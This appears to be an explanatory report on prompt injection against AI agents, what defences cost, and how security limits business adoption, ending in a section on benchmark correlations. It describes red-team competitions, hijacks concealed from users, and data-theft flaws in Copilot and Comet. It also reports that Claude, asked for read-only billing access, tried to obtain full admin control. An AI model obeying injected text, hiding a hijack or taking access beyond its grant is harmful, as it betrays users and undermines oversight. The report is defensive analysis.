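The competitions themselves come closer to a real attack, because participants can see what fails and try something else. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on agents from the leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every agent broke its own security rules. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker can practise on one system and use the attack on another.

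Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a second competition with the British and American government AI institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It had 464 participants and 13 models, and participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports more than 272,000 attacks, and at least some succeeded against each model. Concealment makes the result worse for companies that rely on supervision, because a hijacked invoice agent might still send the clerk watching it an ordinary report that it has paid the supplier.

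The most optimistic figure comes from browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will face, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because next year's attackers will have had time to study the agent. The result is still a large improvement over Opus 4.8.

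### Does a more capable model resist better?

Newer models mostly resist prompt injection better than older ones, but they have also had more training against attacks, so the trend alone can't show whether capability helps. Comparisons among OpenAI's models give mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5: attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were less robust than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks but slightly more robust in OpenAI's indirect tests, where the average attempt succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that agents in the 2025 competition were vulnerable regardless of their size or capability.

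Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, which changed only the training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, produced 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods not used in the training. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

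The two copies started with the same capability, so the difference came from what they had trained on. The researchers attribute this difference partly to repetition. A tool that finds one trick tends to reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist that trick and little else. The sample was small, at forty tasks, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. A developer's claim to have trained on millions of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well its agent will handle a new one.

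Similarly, GPT-6 Astra improved more against familiar attacks than against less familiar ones. OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. If attempts are independent, the corresponding per-attempt rate fell by a factor of about 3.5. Gray Swan's attacks may be harder, but part of Astra's gain on OpenAI's tests probably reflects practice against GPT-Red.

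Capability may still help indirectly. To resist an unfamiliar attack, an agent has to work out whether an action serves the user's request, and a model that understands the request poorly will do this badly. But attackers also benefit from better models. OpenAI builds its automated attackers from its strongest models and expects them to improve as those models do, and criminals with access to a strong model could build similar ones. A company shouldn't assume that next year's model will be safer just because it is better at accounting. The company needs evidence that the developer trained the model against varied attacks and that outsiders then tested it with new ones.

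### Training, filters and confirmation

Training an agent to resist attacks can make it less useful. Models hardened by standard methods sometimes quit whenever the data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. If such a model handled a company's payments, a fraudster could halt them by sending strange invoices.

The Waterloo group's method, PIPETTE, tries to avoid this. It rewards the automated attacker for finding new techniques, then trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Fixed attacks on the trained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who could rewrite their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks. The small Qwen model did not get worse at ordinary tasks in this test, completing 61.86% before training and 64.95% after. Larger agents doing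 longer jobs may perform worse after training.

OpenAI treats training against prompt injection as a continuing race with attackers. For its Atlas browser, it built an automated attacker that tries each attack in a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning. The automated attacker uses this to revise the attack and try again. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. The company has an advantage because outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, but it has to find each weakness before they do.

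Detection filters inspect incoming material and remove anything that looks like an attack. Filters that use a list of forbidden phrases fail because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. Filters built on AI models do better but may remove information the agent needs. In one of the Waterloo group's tests, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. David C prefers techniques that mark outside text as data, such as the one PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls spotlighting. These techniques leave the information in place, but they only make attacks harder.

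A company could instead have a clerk check every email that a filter flags, but attacks are rare, so most flagged emails will be honest. Suppose one in 10,000 emails carries an attack, and the filter flags 95% of attacks and 1% of honest emails. Out of a million emails, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 honest emails. At $40 per check, the clerk's time would cost about $404,000. If the agent would have fallen for every attack, the company pays about $4,250 for each one prevented, which may be a bargain. But if the agent already resists 99% of attacks, the same $404,000 prevents only about one successful attack. Better training of the agent therefore makes this kind of filter harder to justify, unless a single successful attack would be ruinous or the filter rarely flags honest emails.

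A confirmation policy lets the agent read everything but requires it to ask the user before certain actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the policy, the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra it fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while the rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measured mistakes in difficult conditions rather than resistance to prompt injection in particular.

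OpenAI gives the agent this policy as a written instruction, so an attack that overrides the agent's other instructions might override the policy too. A bank that refuses any payment without a code from the company's finance director is safer, because no text in an email can change the bank's software. The confirmation screen also has to get the payment details from a source the agent can't alter. If the agent supplies the supplier's name shown on the screen, the director may approve a transfer to a stranger's account. Frequent requests also make people approve without reading, as happens with other forms of review.

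### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Attackers' success rates matter less if each success does little damage. If attackers make N attempts a year, each succeeds with probability p and a success costs L, the expected yearly loss is

N × p × L

With 1,000 attempts a year, a 0.2% success rate and a loss of $1 million each time, the company loses $2 million a year on average. A much weaker agent that attackers hijack 10% of the time would lose the company only $50,000 a year if the payment software limited each loss to $500. Calculating the average loss doesn't require the attempts to be independent, unlike the formula for the chance of at least one success.

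David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special rights that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf, as when a caller persuades a receptionist to unlock a door. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he thinks they can't fully fix it in a language model, so he recommends using ordinary software to restrict the model's actions. One rule, which he takes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a person's text should have no more rights than that person. For example, a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to order payments from the company's account, because the stranger can't.

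An attacker can steal information through an AI agent that has all three parts of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Such an agent can read a malicious email, find a confidential file and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm by limiting an agent to at most two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. If the job needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

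The invoice agent needs all three, and each can be expensive to give up:

- Without untrusted input, it could accept invoices only through a portal for approved suppliers, and a clerk would have to enter all the others.
- Without access to the accounts, it could read an invoice but not compare it with the order.
- Without outward action, it could only prepare drafts, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does, and a person would have to post each one.

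An agent with only two of these can still do harm. One that reads strangers' messages and publishes replies in the company's name could embarrass its owner without seeing any private data.

Splitting the work between components can recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), uses two language models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that carries out a program step by step. Suppose the finance manager asks it to pay today's invoice from a furniture supplier:

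1. A planning model sees only the manager's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's records, and pay.
2. A reading model, which can't use any tools, sees the email and returns the amount.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before paying, it applies the company's rules, for instance that a bank account number must never come from an email.

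The planning model has fixed the steps before anyone opens the email, so hidden text can't add a new one. This is the closest thing to a parameterised query for an agent, because the email only supplies values to the program. An attacker can still supply a false value, such as $9,000 instead of $900, so software has to compare the amount with the purchase order. CaMeL also can't prevent a misleading summary, because a summary changes what the manager believes without triggering any forbidden action.

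On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That seven-point loss is modest, but somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and the planner works poorly when the next step depends on the contents of a document. For example, it can't plan in advance for a request to follow the instructions in a landlord's letter. Microsoft's FIDES likewise tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to block unsafe flows.

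### Permanent risk and limited damage

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web. Scams persist, but people still bank and shop online because they have become better at spotting them and banks limit the losses. OpenAI expects attacks on agents to become rarer and more expensive in the same way, as it finds and repairs weaknesses faster. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts were more pessimistic, calling the risks "a feature not a bug".

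Attackers who use prompt injection adapt, as scammers do, but the comparison with scams understates how many targets one attack can reach. A fraudster who fools one accounts clerk has to start again with the next, whereas an attack that works on one copy of an agent will often work on thousands. The developer, in turn, can repair every copy in a day, faster than anyone could retrain every clerk. Losses could therefore come in short bursts between the discovery of an attack and its repair, so a low average rate would be a poor guide to losses in the worst week.

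Later results give some support to OpenAI's optimism about reducing the risk. Opus 5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, which all came out after its statement, resist known attacks far better than the models of 2025. Schneier, a security researcher, accepts the improvement in specific cases but still considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general. A finite set of tests can't settle whether he is right, because it covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

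The case for design doesn't depend on whether prompt injection can be cured. If the payment software takes bank details only from the company's records and pays only against an approved order, a fully hijacked invoice agent can do little more than pay the right supplier the wrong amount, within limits the company has chosen. Ordinary software enforces this guarantee, so it would hold even if attackers fooled the model every time. It does depend on the records and rules being sound, so the company also has to stop the agent from editing the supplier file.

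The argument is weaker for general assistants. A programmer can write down the steps for handling routine invoices in advance, but an assistant that handles a manager's whole inbox needs to read strangers' messages, open private files and reply, in an unpredictable order. Any rule strict enough to make the assistant safe would also block much of what the manager wants from it. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI tells Atlas users not to ask the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

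## How far do security weaknesses limit adoption?

So far, security weaknesses have limited what companies let AI agents do more than whether companies use them. Large firms are using more agents, although nobody has solved prompt injection. But many of these agents take only a few steps before a person has to intervene, partly because an attacker could do far more harm with an agent with wider powers.

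### What organisations delegate

The broadest figures count any use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write one advertisement counts. Until November 2025 it asked only about producing goods or services, so older figures aren't comparable.

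About 117,000 businesses, around 10% of those asked, answered a longer questionnaire in the same survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with existing tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their employer was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Scaling agents in one business function was enough to count, and no single function exceeded 12% across the whole sample.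 The share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with about one in five firms in the Census. Most of the gap comes from who answered, since more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for billion-dollar companies, while most American firms are tiny.

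*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how much agents may do on their own, which the two surveys above do not show. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial with real users. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Just over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and somebody is on hand to notice them.

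The researchers recruited many respondents through their own contacts and events, and the models have improved since, so the percentages are best read as describing careful early adopters in 2025.

AI developers are a favourable case for adoption, because they know their models well and employ many people who can supervise them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. OpenAI found that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such help is a poor guide to what the agents could do unsupervised. The interventions probably had little to do with attackers, since a research agent inside an AI company reads far less mail from strangers than an agent that processes invoices.

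### How security ranks among the obstacles

Survey results on how much security matters vary with who is surveyed. The North Carolina Department of Commerce used Census data on firms in the state that had no plans to use AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, and Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a paper on firms in several European countries.

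| Who answered | Most common obstacle | Privacy or security | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | AI doesn't apply to the business (63%) | About 22% | Lack of knowledge (22%), cost (7%) |
| Workers at small American businesses | Privacy or security (47%) | 47% | Unclear use (41%), lack of skills (41%) |
| European firms with little or no AI use | Lack of skills | Data privacy comes next | Ethics, fit with existing systems |

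None of these surveys separately measures concern about agents being hijacked. Their questions cover AI in general and combine security with privacy. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) cites a Gallup poll with an even broader category, in which nearly half of the workers who don't use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. An employee who won't paste a customer's medical record into a chatbot, to protect the customer's privacy, would still refuse if prompt injection were solved.

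People also don't always act on the worries they report. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, and that about 74% of those users had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they may be keener on new tools than most.

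Firms are meeting their own adoption forecasts, at least for AI in general, which suggests that no unforeseen obstacle is stopping them. TechInformed (2026) describes a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of businesses expected, late in 2025, to use AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% did. However, firms may have already allowed for security problems in their forecasts.

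Teams that have deployed agents worry most about whether the agents work. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The teams they interviewed also put correctness ahead of security. But a study of deployed agents leaves out every agent that a security department rejected. The teams in it could worry less about attacks because they had already restricted what their agents could do. Those restrictions matter because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

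Cost also limits adoption. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Firms that reported the largest benefits from AI were about three times as likely as others to say cost had limited their use of coding agents. Cost therefore seems to matter more once a firm relies heavily on agents, while a lack of skills or of an obvious use stops firms much earlier.

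A test at Meta is an example of poor reliability holding back a product. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can telephone American businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* recounts a Reuters report, based on internal company posts, that Meta had given half of its employees a version in which human contractors make the calls Muse can't complete. One employee had complained that an insurance company hung up whenever it noticed the caller was an AI. A Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time and that calls made by AI alone did worse.

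The human callers then created another privacy problem. One employee warned that Meta was "one bug away" from giving them information they didn't need. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to add protections before any release.

Google had a similar experience with Duplex, an earlier calling system. In 2019 a human caller started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so roughly 36% had a human caller for at least part of the call. Today's models are far more capable, but neither better models nor better security will help when an insurance company refuses to talk to a machine.

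### Is prompt injection the single blocker?

In its article *Protect Your Prompts*, the security software company Tanium quotes Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption" of agents.

Kolter made the remark at the Paris AI Security Forum in February 2025, and it sounds less sweeping in the transcript, *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (Kolter, 2025). His example was an assistant that reads and answers his email. He said he couldn't use one because anybody could send it a message telling it to forward university acceptance letters. He was describing the situation at the time, and added that nobody knew how to fix the problem yet, but that researchers had made a lot of progress and companies had a clear business reason to solve it. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells protection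 against such attacks, and sits on OpenAI's board, so he has a stake both in companies taking the problem seriously and in agents succeeding.

The claim doesn't hold for all agents. Large firms' use of agents grew by half in the year to mid-2026, although prompt injection still had no cure. Models did become much harder to hijack over that period, which may have helped, so the growth is partly consistent with what Kolter expected. But many of the agents that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied worked inside companies under close supervision, and their builders cited errors more than attacks as the reason for that supervision. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not fix those errors.

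Kolter's claim is much closer to the truth for the assistant he was describing, which reads strangers' messages and can act on private accounts. Even with that assistant, a user would have other reasons to hesitate. For example, it might accept the wrong invitation.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a weaker claim by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, who said in a talk that prompt injection could hamper the development of AI.

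### What attackers have done so far

The best-known flaw in an office product is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could have used a single email to make Copilot leak internal information, without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said none had been affected.

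Two months later Brave, which makes a rival browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Comet's assistant could open the user's email while reading a public web page, so a stranger's comment on that page could lead it to hand over a login code from the inbox. The code would have let an attacker into the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave later tested it and found that it didn't fully solve the problem.

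Some attacks on agents work even if the model never follows an attacker's instructions. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an attack on a coding agent and at first treated it as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website involved, and Willison agreed. The attack exploited the agent's working environment. A company that judged the agent only by its resistance to prompt injection would have missed this weakness.

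Researchers found both product flaws, so the flaws show that attacks are possible but not that criminals have carried them out. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told Tanium that there hadn't been a large wave of attacks because companies hadn't yet deployed agents widely. He expected agents to become easy targets once they did. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August 2026. This fits Vassilev's expectation but doesn't show that criminals have made money with the tools.

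A small number of known attacks could mean that agents are hard to hijack, that companies have given them little worth stealing, or that victims haven't noticed. Only the first explanation would justify giving agents more power. A company that has never lost money through an agent that only writes drafts has learned very little about what would happen if the same agent could release payments.

### Weaker agents instead of no agents

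Most of the restrictions in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues limit what an agent can do without taking it out of use. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Some teams let an agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where other software checks the result before it goes live. Agents that deal with customers have tighter limits. They can search only certain documents, and they must follow a fixed sequence of actions and stop for approval at critical steps. These measures limit the damage from ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the restriction is due to security alone.

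Browser agents show the effect of security more clearly, because they read pages written by strangers. OpenAI's Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can compare office chairs on public websites but can't use the accounts its owner is signed in to. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers entirely for the time being. A company that followed this advice could still use a coding agent or an invoice agent, so a survey of AI adoption would barely reflect the ban.

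An example with invented figures shows why a company would often choose a weaker agent over none. Suppose an invoice agent that releases payments itself would save $100,000 a year in clerks' time, while one that only prepares drafts would save $70,000. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 0.2% of them succeed against the paying agent, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $100,000

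This wipes out everything the paying agent saves. If a clerk stops every fraudulent draft, the drafting agent still saves $70,000, so the company buys that one instead. Poor security costs the company $30,000 a year in savings, but McKinsey would count it as a user of agents either way. The paying agent becomes the better choice only when fewer than 0.06% of attacks succeed. Resistance to attack could therefore improve a good deal without changing the company's choice, until a small further improvement makes it switch to the paying agent.

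Restrictions also make agents slower and less convenient to use, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. A restriction that interrupts users many times a day may not last. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They seem to have paid attention to the plans and approved individual actions with little thought, though any of those actions might have been dangerous.

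Users also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that habit and trust mattered as well as capability. Experienced users kept watching, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they interrupted the agent more often than beginners did.

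The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells the models in question, concluded that people give them less freedom than they can handle. That conclusion is about how difficult a task the models can handle, not how well they resist attacks. A user who limits a capable agent's freedom because a web page might hijack it isn't necessarily being too cautious.

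### Why programmers accept the risk

Coding agents have spread quickly despite these weaknesses. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users use it for an average of 20 hours a week. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents at large organisations said their employer was scaling coding agents.

One reason is that programmers can check much of the work quickly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe coding as a rare case where tests and compilers give an agent fast feedback, while a mistake in insurance work may show up only when a claim loses money. Programmers can also undo most mistakes because their tools keep every earlier version of the code, and a change usually has to pass some review before customers see it. The benefits are also large and easy to see. Nearly a third of Tinkoff and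 colleagues' respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

Nobody can undo a leak of secrets, and a coding agent often works on a computer that also holds passwords and keys to the company's servers. Willison endorses the advice to run unattended coding agents only in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to such keys. These restrictions are easier to apply to programming than to most office work, because an agent can write and test a program for hours without contacting anybody, while an agent that answers customers has to send messages.

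Anthropic responded to the large number of approval requests by having software handle most of them. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but at first left it optional for large enterprises so that their administrators could review the change.

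To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

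The testers had no project of their own to protect, so employees working on their company's systems might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It looked at real use too, but only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

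Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of OpenAI's Codex. Without the classifier, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so it explains little of their result. The attacks had been designed against an older Claude model, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better. OpenAI has since updated Codex, which could change the comparison.

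Agents can give companies reason to distrust them even when no attacker is involved. In 2026, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing at Anthropic, but it tried to get full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most of the conditions that make the risk acceptable in programming are absent when an agent pays invoices. A company can restore yesterday's code in minutes but may never recover money sent to a criminal's account. An invoice agent also has to read mail from strangers, so it can't be isolated from them.

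## Does skill in one profession carry over to others?

Better AI models tend to be better at almost everything researchers test, but even the best are far weaker in some kinds of work than in others. Three different claims about this are easy to confuse:

- Models that are better in one field tend to be better in others. This is a correlation between models.
- A given model is equally good in every field. This is about how even one model's skills are.
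- Training a model in one field makes it better in another. This is about cause and effect, and it is what domain transfer requires.

The correlation can be perfect even when each model's skills are very uneven. The table gives an invented example, with the share of one-hour tasks that each of three models completes.

| Model | Programming | Bookkeeping | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30% | 20% | 2% |
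| Middle | 60% | 45% | 6% |
| Newest | 90% | 70% | 12% |

A company that knew only the programming scores could rank the three models correctly for the other two fields, but it could not tell whether the best one was good enough. The newest model fails 88% of the robot programming tasks, so letting it program the company's robots would be a serious mistake. The table also does not show whether practice in programming helped with bookkeeping.

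### A common factor in benchmark scores

The evidence for the correlation is strong. Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other subjects. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, though a later passage swaps the two figures. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a similar result by Ilić and Gignac, who found a mean correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests.

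Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago, and they call what the tests have in common general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) applies their methods to AI models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and notes that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

A common factor is a single number for each model, chosen to explain as much of the variation in benchmark scores as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one factor explained only about half the variance in a set of benchmarks that also included video, games and computer use.

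Even a strong common factor leaves a lot of room for error in predicting the score on any one test. If the factor explains half the variance in a score, the typical error of predictions based on it is √(1 − 0.5), or 71%, of the error from always guessing the average score. If it explains 75% of the variance, the typical error is still half of that from guessing the average.

Epoch's Capabilities Index, or ECI, expresses general capability as one number per model. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

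s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch reports that this single dimension fits the scores very well.

The formula counts a weakness shared by models in one field as a difficult benchmark, so the index can fit the scores well even if the models are much worse in that field than in others. In a hypothetical example with an α of 0.1, a model at 150 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 in one field but only 5% on a benchmark of difficulty 180 in another. A model at 160 would score 88% and 12%. The index would fit all four scores perfectly, although both models are poor in the second field.

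Epoch also calculates separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. These indices can't show which field is improving fastest, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

### What the common factor leaves out

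After removing the common factor, Epoch found one weaker and only borderline significant pattern. Some models were better than expected at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. The remaining variation looked like noise.

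Some of that noise could still be real skill. This kind of analysis can detect a separate ability only if several benchmarks measure it. If only one benchmark tested bookkeeping, a model that was especially good at bookkeeping would look much like one that got lucky on that test.

The correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Epoch warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because those models will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of all ages. Choosing between this autumn's models is harder for a company, because they are closer in ability and benchmarks may rank them differently. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) calculated how uncertain such rankings are for an older set of models and questions. For each of three abilities, it found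 that any of the five highest-scoring models could plausibly have been the best.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse and economically valuable, but it can only use what others have built or what it can run itself. Its general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 for its cybersecurity index. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the benchmarks it studied. Tests of those skills might fit the common factor as well as existing benchmarks do, but nobody can infer that from maths and coding scores.

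The number of factors also depends partly on the analyst's choices. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* used three because that number gave stable results. Those factors partly reflected which benchmark each question came from. *One Capability or Many?* reports that two tests for a single capability give conflicting results on benchmarks of economic work. One test measures how scores vary together, and the other measures how well some scores predict the rest.

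The correlation appears in several datasets and between quite different subjects, so it isn't purely an artefact, but its size depends on which models and tests researchers include.

Epoch offers two explanations for why models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want versatile models. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Experiments that change a model's training in one field and test it in another would provide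 better evidence.

### How uneven one model's skills are

A model's percentage scores on two benchmarks can't show whether it is equally good in both fields, because one test may be harder. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, METR estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields.

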